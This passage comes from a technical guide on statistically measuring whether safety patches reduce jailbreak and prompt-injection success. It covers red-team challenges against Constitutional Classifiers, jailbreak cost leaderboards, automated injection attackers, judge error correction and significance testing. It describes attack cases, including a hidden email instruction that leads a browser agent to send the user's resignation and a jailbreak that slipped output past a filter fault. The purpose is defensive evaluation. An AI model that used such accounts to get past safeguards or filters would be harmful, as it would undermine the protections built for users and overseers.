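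Skill is harder to equalise. If one team attacks the old version in March and the patched version in June, it starts the second round with three more months of practice, and public jailbreak methods will have improved too. Both make the patch look weaker than it is. If the developer hires a new team for the second round, any difference in results might be due to the team rather than the patch.

It is better to test both versions at the same time and assign attackers to them at random. This takes many attackers, because a few of them find most of the serious breaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which only four of 339 participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions. If Anthropic had split the participants at random between two equally strong versions, there would have been about a one in eight chance that all four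 ended up in the same group, which would have made the other version look unbreakable.

With fewer attackers, the developer can have each attacker try both versions, half starting with the old one and half with the new one. Differences in skill then largely cancel out. However, attackers will carry tricks from the first version to the second, and those tricks may transfer better in one direction than the other. This doesn't affect the first round, so the developer should report that round's results separately.

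### Time to the first break

If attackers eventually break both versions, the developer can still compare how long it took. Suppose five teams each spend up to 40 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in the old version, and another five do the same with the patched version. The teams testing the old version succeed after 2, 5, 8, 12 and 30 hours. Two of the teams testing the patched version succeed, after 10 and 25 hours, and the other three find nothing.

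The average time to a break was 11.4 hours for the old version. The two teams that broke the patched version averaged 17.5 hours, but this leaves out the three teams that had not broken it when testing stopped at 40 hours. Counting those three as 40 hours each raises the average to 31, which is still too low because they would have needed longer than 40. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the true value lies beyond the point where measurement stopped.

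One way to use censored results is to divide the total hours of effort by the number of breaks, which gives 57/5 = 11.4 hours per break for the old version and 155/2 = 77.5 for the patched one. This assumes that a break is equally likely in every hour of work, which is doubtful because attackers learn as they go and may run out of ideas. A safer summary is the share of teams that have not yet succeeded at each point. After 12 hours, one in five teams had not broken the old version, and four in five had not broken the patched one. After 40 hours, the shares were zero and three in five.

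The time limit should be fixed in advance. If teams can stop whenever they like, those that are stuck will tend to leave early. Their unfinished runs will then look like short tests of the patch, even though getting stuck is evidence that the patch is strong.

AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model and over seven hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long.

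This suggests real progress, but it is a single comparison between two models and does not isolate the effect of any patch. The two times also aren't directly comparable. The expert broke the first model in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known weakness, so that time excludes the work of discovering it. The model that took seven hours required a new jailbreak, and if someone had already published one, it might have taken only 10 minutes too. Practice may have biased the comparison the other way by making AISI's testers faster in the second test.

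AISI adds that biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas and that progress elsewhere has been much more limited. It also says that a model's compliance does not show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could use them. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

### The price of a jailbreak

Attackers' costs can also be measured in money, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Security Leaderboard* for FAR.AI, whose test of DeepSeek appeared in the previous section. They gathered 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500. They tried each candidate on a few harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.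 Promising candidates went on to larger tests, and those that succeeded on at least 75% of an area's 72 requests counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random candidates | In 500 expert candidates | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

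The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the cost of testing the model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The last two figures are statistical lower bounds because no universal jailbreaks were found, so FAR.AI did not spend $14,200 on either model. Finding none among 1,000 candidates is still compatible with about three in every 1,000 being universal, as the section "Watching for failures after release and estimating those not yet seen" explains. At that rate, an attacker would have to test more than 300 candidates on average to find one, and the bound is the estimated cost of doing so. A lucky attacker could pay much less. If no combination of these building blocks is universal, this search would fail however much the attacker spent.

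The bound, unlike the two averages, is calculated for an attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests, confirms the survivors on about 100 and stops at the first success. For that attacker, the median cost over the five areas is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. The two unbroken models were therefore at least 87 times as expensive to break as Grok, whereas the headline figures imply 245 times. If the attacker skips the screening, Grok's median rises to $925. The dollar amounts depend heavily on such assumptions, but the order of the models stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

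*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area tested. The full results include no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement makes clear that the prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and are not market prices.

The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attackers. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that refine an attack by repeatedly querying the target, because running them at this scale would have cost too much, and their red-teamer did not tailor the 500 candidates to any one model. A developer could therefore train a model to resist these 67 building blocks and raise its price above $14,200 without making it much harder to break for someone who invents new ones.

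The comparison between two versions of the same model may be the most useful part for a developer. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number. It also had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

Anthropic has published several rounds of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the first ones on examples that a language model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

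They reported two main tests in January 2025. In the first, about 183 people spent two months attacking a prototype. Each tried to make it answer the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

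This is a censored result with no comparison group, since nobody put the same effort into attacking the model without its filters. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which made it impractical to release. One submission seemed to answer everything, but it exploited a fault in the surrounding software that let some text through after a filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the filters, but a developer measuring the failure rate of the whole service should count it.

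The second test compared automatically generated jailbreak prompts with and without improved filters for chemical weapons content. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. Some of the prompts targeted systems with filters, which made the test harder than a replay of old jailbreaks, but nobody revised them after seeing how these filters responded. The researchers also set the filters' thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks in their dataset as possible, so the prompts were probably not fully held out.

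The baseline in such a test depends on which system the attackers were trying to beat. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the human red-teamers' prompts on a model with ordinary safety training and no filters, and only about 14% succeeded, compared with 86% of the automated prompts. The topics and grading differed, but the human prompts probably also did worse partly because the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the filters. The improved filters did better than the prototype on the replayed prompts, but Sharma and colleagues warn that this result may not be representative because the red-teamers had never attacked the improved version.

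In the public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking a newer version. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a report written then would have recorded no break. Four people succeeded in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in live use.

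*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems by the number of serious breaks per query, because some systems received far more attacks than others. A break was serious if one attack got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious breaks | Queries | Breaks per 100,000 queries |
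|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One filter that reads the answer alongside the question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Production system, which also monitors the model's activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the rounds are not directly comparable because the filters protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards before testing the third system. There were also very few breaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

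The third system shows how much a result of "no break" depends on who is attacking. Participants in the reward programme sent it 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Before testing begins, the developer and the attackers also need to agree on what counts as a break. In June 2026, 0DIN had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5, while FAR.AI found no universal one a month later. Willison (2026) reports that a jailbreak prompted the US government's decision to suspend access to the model, and that Anthropic described that jailbreak as potentially narrow and not universal. All three statements can be true because a jailbreak can work on some requests without working on most.

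### Training against newly found attacks

A developer can also make an adaptive attacker part of the patching process. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop of this kind for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and send emails for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, rewarding it when they worked. Before settling on a final version, this attacker could test an idea in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email with hidden instructions led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

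Whenever the automated attacker found a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI used it to train the agent and improve the surrounding safeguards. By December 2025, the company had given all Atlas users an agent trained this way. It expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved and wants to keep making attacks harder. The post doesn't report success rates from before or after the update, or how long the attacker took to find a new weakness. It therefore shows that the process finds and responds to attacks, but not how much safer the agent became.

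OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) does give such figures for a later automated attacker. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that the model's general abilities did not suffer and that it did not start refusing legitimate requests, but the post gives no numbers for this.

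In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The post does not say whether the two had equal time or equal attempts. Even so, after this result a developer can't assume that people are the hardest attackers to stop, although they were in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

The 0.05% is still a poor guide to what a new attacker could do. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red wrote, then tested it against GPT-Red. The test scenarios were new, and GPT-Red can revise a prompt after seeing how the model responds, but GPT-Red had finished training before GPT-5.6 was trained to resist it. A fairer test would be to train two new attackers from the same starting model with the same computing power, one against GPT-5.6 and the other against an earlier version. OpenAI could then compare how long each took to find its first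 successful attack.

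## Correcting for mistakes in scoring

All the success rates in the previous sections depend on a judge, and judges miss some real failures and flag some safe outputs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it flags. Unless these mistakes happen to cancel out, the measured failure rate will differ from the true one. A patch can also change how often the judge makes each mistake, so the model may seem safer when only its writing style has changed.

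### How errors distort a failure rate

The outputs that a judge flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms, so on average

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and a patch halves the true failure rate from 10% to 5%. In 1,000 outputs from the old version, the judge catches 90 of the 100 real failures and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 safe outputs, so the measured rate is 13.5%. In 1,000 outputs from the patched version, the judge catches 45 of the 50 real failures and wrongly flags about 47 of the 950 safe outputs, so the measured rate is 9.25%. The measured rate falls by only about a third, even though real failures halve. More than half of the outputs flagged after the patch are safe.

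A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to predict this distortion. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail 50% of the time, with a judge that scores about 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second.

### Working back to the true rate

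The equation above can be rewritten as measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). In the example, it turns 13.5% back into (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%, and 9.25% back into 5%.

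When failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the FPR. The table applies the correction to the 80 and 50 failures in the running example, with a TPR of 0.90:

| FPR | True rate before | True rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 37.5% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 50% |
| 4% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 75% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 100% |

The same two counts could thus mean that the patch removed just over a third of the failures or all of them. The fall in percentage points varies only between 3.3 and 3.5, because the correction subtracts the same FPR from both rates. If the judge treats both versions alike, a developer who is unsure of the FPR can trust the fall in points much more than the percentage reduction.

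With an FPR of 6%, the corrected rate after the patch would be −1.2%. Negative rates are impossible, but the formula can produce them when the measured rate is low by chance or the estimate of the FPR is too high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, replaced such results with zero. A corrected rate set to zero in this way does not show that no failures remain.

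The correction divides by the difference between the TPR and FPR, so when the two are close, a small error in the measured rate becomes a large error in the corrected rate. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of 1.2 points in the corrected rate. With a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, it becomes an error of ten points. If the TPR and FPR are equal, the judge flags harmful and safe outputs equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

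### When the patch changes the judge's errors

Now suppose that a patch leaves the true failure rate at 10% but makes the model write its harmful answers more hesitantly. The judge's TPR on the new outputs drops to 0.60, while its FPR stays at 0.05. In 1,000 outputs, the judge now catches 60 of the 100 failures and still raises 45 false alarms, so the measured rate is 10.5%. The failure rate appears to have fallen by about a fifth from the earlier 13.5%.

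Correcting both rates with the old version's TPR and FPR makes the mistake worse. The patched version's rate becomes (10.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 6.5%, so a patch that did nothing seems to have removed more than a third of the failures.

Judges can be very sensitive to style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites experiments in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which two judges often wrongly scored one of Claude 2.1's ways of answering safely as a failure, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The same study scored a jailbreak on two later Claude models, and the choice of judge determined which model seemed safer. A rule-based judge put the jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge put it at 64% and 36%.

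Good measurements of how a defence changes a judge's errors are harder to find. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* compared four judges with human labels, and all four were more accurate on outputs from defended models. The most accurate judge agreed with the humans on 82% of undefended outputs and 90% of defended ones. However, the researchers had deliberately included four experiments with questionable automatic labels. The reported percentages fit 350 undefended outputs and 150 defended ones, which suggests that all four experiments were in the undefended group. The defended outputs may therefore have been easier to score.

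### Judges close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, is the most pessimistic of the recent studies. Its researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and tested them on four open models with between about one billion and 32 billion weights. They used five attacks: sending the requests directly many times, GCG and PAIR (both described earlier), a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, and best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt.

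A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every output, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted anything from 3 upwards as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for another 4,272, a total of 6,642 (the paper gives 6,442 in one place). By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flagged outputs were real failures, although the text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.

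The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold for flagging an output did not help much. A judge called JailJudge had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.64 on Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack, while guessing would give 0.5.

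Accuracy also varied between topics and between individual requests. The researchers propose keeping only the 41 requests that the judges scored most accurately, which raises average accuracy to 70% from either 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). Part of that gain is probably luck, because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Taking a majority vote among judges is also unreliable, because on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

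These results show that, under these attacks, a flagged output was weak evidence of a real failure. They do not show that judges are close to guessing on a typical set of outputs, because the researchers left out everything that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, including most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. StrongREJECT had already misclassified the harmless outputs that remained, so other judges were likely to misclassify them too. The exclusion also means that the labels can't be used to estimate how many real failures StrongREJECT missed.

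*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results for six judges on two sets of human-labelled outputs. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. On 330 non-refusal outputs from GPT-4o mini, it was right 95.2% of the time and had an FPR of 3.9%. The other reported scores imply a TPR of about 92%, so JADES had rates close to those of the invented judge in this section. A simpler judge, JailbreakBench, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the outputs it flagged were harmless. Only 73 of the 330 outputs were real failures, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78% of the time.

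Since Mu's 330 outputs also exclude refusals, a lack of easy cases can't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The judges, attacks and models differed too, and only *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected outputs that had already triggered another judge. A developer can't assume that either study's error rates apply to a new patch.

### False alarms over many attempts

False alarms accumulate in ASR@N because a single one makes a request count as broken. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer to a request and the judge's mistakes are independent. The earlier formula for repeated attempts then applies, with the FPR in place of p. With an FPR of 5%, the request is almost certain to count as broken within 100 attempts. Even with an FPR of 0.1%, the chance is 63% within 1,000 attempts. Real judges' mistakes are not independent, since a judge may flag every version of one refusal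 and no version of another. But a judge accurate enough to measure ASR@1 may still be useless for ASR@100, which could stay near 100% however well the patch worked.

Best-of-N attacks are especially prone to this problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested them with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures.

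Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision corrects for false alarms but doesn't account for missed failures. With the invented judge, two-thirds of the outputs flagged before the patch are real failures, which gives an estimated failure rate of 9% instead of the true 10%. If the patch changes only the style, 60 of the 105 flagged outputs are real failures, and the estimate falls to 6%. The developer would conclude that the patch had removed a third of the failures when it had removed none.

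*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the budget allows, it is safer for a person to confirm at least one real failure before counting the request as broken. Another option is a stricter judge. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces one open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks, and its method prioritizes avoiding false alarms even if it misses more real failures. That suits tests with many attempts, but the developer still needs to measure how many real failures the judge misses.

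### Which correction to use

Recent papers disagree about how to combine a judge's verdicts with a smaller number of human labels. The main alternative to Rogan and Gladen's formula is prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's failure rate on all the outputs and subtracts the average gap between its verdicts and the human labels. For the old version in the example, the judge's rate is 13.5% and the true rate is 10%, so the gap is 3.5 points.

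Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula because it still works if the true failure rate changes, provided that the TPR and FPR stay the same. The table shows what happens if a developer labels only the old version's outputs and uses them to correct the patched version's rate:

| Effect of the patch | True rate after | Judge's rate | Rogan–Gladen | Subtracting the old gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
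| Halves failures | 5.0% | 9.25% | 5.0% | 5.75% |
| Changes only the style | 10.0% | 10.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

Lee and colleagues are right about the first case, but neither method works in the second. A developer can't tell which case applies without labelling some of the patched version's outputs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reused error rates can mislead badly. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% confidence interval 19 to 49). The difference between the judge's TPR and FPR was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

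Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models. The test used questions with known answers, but the same arithmetic applies to safety.

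If the developer labels a random sample of each version's outputs, there is little reason to prefer Rogan and Gladen's formula. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is then more precise in large samples. They also derive the most precise method possible, which for yes-or-no verdicts amounts to using the labels to find out what each verdict is worth:

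true rate = measured rate × share of flagged outputs that are failures + (1 − measured rate) × share of passed outputs that are failures.

Suppose people label 250 randomly chosen outputs from one version, and the judge scores so many others that the measured rate is practically exact. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the approximate margins of error at 95% confidence are:

| Method | True rate of 10% | True rate of 5% |
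|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.7 points | ±2.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.3 points | ±3.2 points |
| Labels for each verdict | ±2.5 points | ±2.1 points |

At a true rate of 5%, Rogan and Gladen's formula is less precise than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that human labels alone are sometimes better, and they found this with all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. Using the labels for each verdict is the most precise method at both rates.

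### Labelling outputs from both versions

A developer can put this advice into practice in five steps:

1. Run both versions on the same test prompts and have the same judge score every output.
2. From each version separately, draw a random sample of flagged outputs and a random sample of passed ones.
3. Mix all the samples together, hide the version and the judge's verdict, and have people label each output using the written safety rules. Two people should label some of the outputs independently, to measure how often they disagree.
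4. Calculate each version's true rate from its own labels, using the formula based on the two verdicts.
5. Repeat the whole calculation thousands of times on randomly resampled prompts and labels, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The last step, a bootstrap, includes uncertainty about the judge's error rates in the final interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* drew new values for these rates 10,000 times. The section "Testing whether the difference is larger than chance" covers the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect judge.

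The formula in step 4 also corrects for labelling a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones. Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of outputs. People label 100 flagged outputs and find 67 failures, then label 200 passed outputs and find 2. The estimated true failure rate is 0.135 × 67% + 0.865 × 1%, or 9.9%. Without weighting, the judge would appear to catch 67 of 69 failures, or 97%. The correct estimate is 91%, because each passed output in the sample represents about three times as many outputs as each flagged one.

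Timm and colleagues followed part of this procedure when they checked the judge for FAR.AI's leaderboard. Their red-teamers labelled 600 outputs, including many that the judge had scored as safe, and disagreed with the judge on 84. They then labelled those 84 again without seeing the earlier labels or the judge's verdicts. Of the 74 failures the judge seemed to have missed, 16 turned out not to be failures, and 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms were real failures. After these corrections, the judge's false positive rate was 2.3%. It missed 23.6% of real failures overall, and the share ranged from 11% in cyberattacks to 33% in biology.

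These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy. The red-teamers rechecked only the disagreements, so they did not catch any mistakes they shared with the judge. For the two models that were easiest to break, Timm and colleagues also sampled about equal numbers of flagged and passed outputs and did not reweight them. If the judge flagged fewer than half of those models' outputs in the full test, it missed a larger share of failures than these figures suggest.

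For GPT-5.5, the first round of labels contained five failures, all of which the judge had missed. After the second round, none of the five counted as a failure. The 100 labelled outputs from Claude Opus 4.7 contained no failures either, so nobody could estimate the judge's TPR on either model. The same will happen to a developer whose patch works well, because few real failures will be left to test the judge on. The formula based on verdicts does not need a TPR, but people then have to read many passed outputs to rule out a small share of missed failures.

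## Testing whether the difference is larger than chance

Even with a perfect judge, a fall from 80 failures to 50 might be luck. Another 1,000 prompts from the same source, or a second run of the same ones, would have given different counts. A statistical test compares the observed change with what chance alone would usually produce. Safety researchers often skip this step. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (Machado, Macedo and colleagues, 2025) looked at 40 papers on language-model safety evaluation and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse their reported success rates.

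### Two separate samples

Suppose the developer tested the old version on one random sample of 1,000 prompts and the patched version on another. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically lands from the true value by chance. For a failure rate p measured on n independent cases, it is

√[p(1 − p)/n].

This gives standard errors of 0.86 percentage points for the 8% rate and 0.69 points for the 5% rate. To get the standard error of the difference, we square the two numbers, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 1.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting standard errors beside every score.

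The observed fall of 3 points is 2.7 times its standard error, a ratio called z. If the patch did nothing, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.6% of the time. This probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96.

A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the developer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true fall. The whole interval is above zero, so the patch probably helped, but it may have removed anywhere from a tenth of the failures to well over half. The interval accounts only for chance, not for biased scoring or a change in the source of the prompts.

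### The same prompts on both versions

A developer who runs both versions on the same prompts can usually measure the change more precisely, because a difficult prompt is difficult for both. Suppose that 50 prompts fail only before the patch, 20 fail only after it, 30 fail both times and 900 pass both times. The totals are still 80 failures before the patch and 50 after it.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the 70 prompts whose result changed. If the two versions had the same overall failure rate, each changed prompt would be equally likely to be a repair or a new failure, like the toss of a fair coin. We would expect about 35 of each, but there are 50 repairs. With b repairs and c new failures,

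z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 30/√70 = 3.6.

The p-value is about 0.0004. The standard error of the fall is now 0.83 points, and the 95% interval narrows to between 1.4 and 4.6 points.

How much pairing helps depends on how many results changed. All these splits produce the same totals, and the first and last are the limits on repaired cases derived earlier:

| Repaired | Newly failing | z |
|---|---|---|
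| 30 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 45 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 50 | 2.6 |

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a version of McNemar's test to check whether methods for making models cheaper to run also make them less accurate. One method lowered the accuracy of a small Llama model by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop was clearly significant. If we treat the two runs as separate samples, the standard error is about 0.44 points and the drop is not significant.

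Machado and colleagues did not use this advantage. They sent each of seven models the same 520 harmful requests with and without small additions to the prompt, but used a test meant for separate samples to compare the results. They still found that minor wording changes could significantly alter the attack success rate, so a patched model and its unpatched version need to be tested with exactly the same wording.

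The paired results also show the 20 apparent new failures that the totals hide. Some may be random variation. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, or ran it on different hardware or software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores changed even at temperature 0. At that rate, 13 to 28 of the 1,000 prompts would change without a patch. McNemar's test allows for such changes because they are equally likely in both directions, but repeated runs are needed to tell which of the 20 failures are real.

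### When the numbers are small

The z calculations rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which describes small counts badly. If only five prompts change and all five are repairs, the formula gives z = 2.2 and a p-value of 2.5%. But five flips of a fair coin come up all heads or all tails 6.25% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level. An exact two-sided test can't reach that level unless at least six prompts change. The approximation is unreliable with fewer than about 25 changed prompts, and there is little reason to use it at all, since a computer does the exact calculation instantly.

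Intervals have the same problem. The usual 95% interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* by simulating thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller samples. Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but failure rates in safety tests are often close to zero, where the approximation is least accurate. For 2 failures in 100 cases, the usual interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible negative rates.

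Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. The Wilson interval for 2 failures in 100 is 0.6% to 7.0%. They also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples, so the bootstrap recommended in the previous section to account for the judge's errors is less reliable when there are few tests.

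Miller defends the usual formulas for tests with many questions. The choice of method hardly matters for the 1,000 prompts in the running example, but it does matter once the developer breaks the results down by type of harm and has 40 prompts in each group.

### Cases that fail together

The calculations so far assume that cases are independent. Ten attempts at one prompt are not independent, and neither are ten prompts that use the same trick, because a trick that works on the model once will probably work again.

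Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always have the same result. With m cases in each group, clustering multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 50 attack families of 20 prompts each, and ρ is only 0.1. The design effect is 2.9, so the 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 345 independent ones. With separate samples, z drops from 2.7 to 1.6 and the result is no longer significant. With paired results, the relevant correlation is among the changes within a family. If that is also 0.1, z drops from 3.6 to 2.1.

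Miller's solution is the clustered standard error. For each prompt, the developer takes the change in its result and subtracts the average change, then adds up these numbers within each family to get a family total D. The standard error is

√(sum of D² over all families)/n.

If the prompts in a family tend to change together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

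Qiu (2026) measured the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by repeatedly drawing test sets from a large pool of mathematics problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score just 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, but it was typically only 0.03 for programming tasks from the same repository, so a developer has to estimate the correlation for each kind of test.

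Clustered methods are also unreliable when there are very few groups. When Qiu used a bootstrap that resampled whole groups, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two repositories. Similarly, a test with three attack families has too few to show how much families differ in general. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier test results and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. However, coverage was only 76% in the ten-template test for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which is the counterpart of ASR@16, so intervals for ASR@N on clustered prompts call for particular caution.

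### Anthropic's browser pilot

The August 2025 pilot of Claude for Chrome shows how much clustering can matter. In the tests mentioned earlier, which used 123 cases grouped into 29 scenarios, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The agent acted without asking the user to confirm risky actions. Anthropic did not report a confidence interval for the 12.4-point drop.

As a rough illustration, if we treat the results as 123 independent cases for each version, the fall has a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% interval of about 3 to 22 points. The safeguards seem to have helped, though by an uncertain amount.

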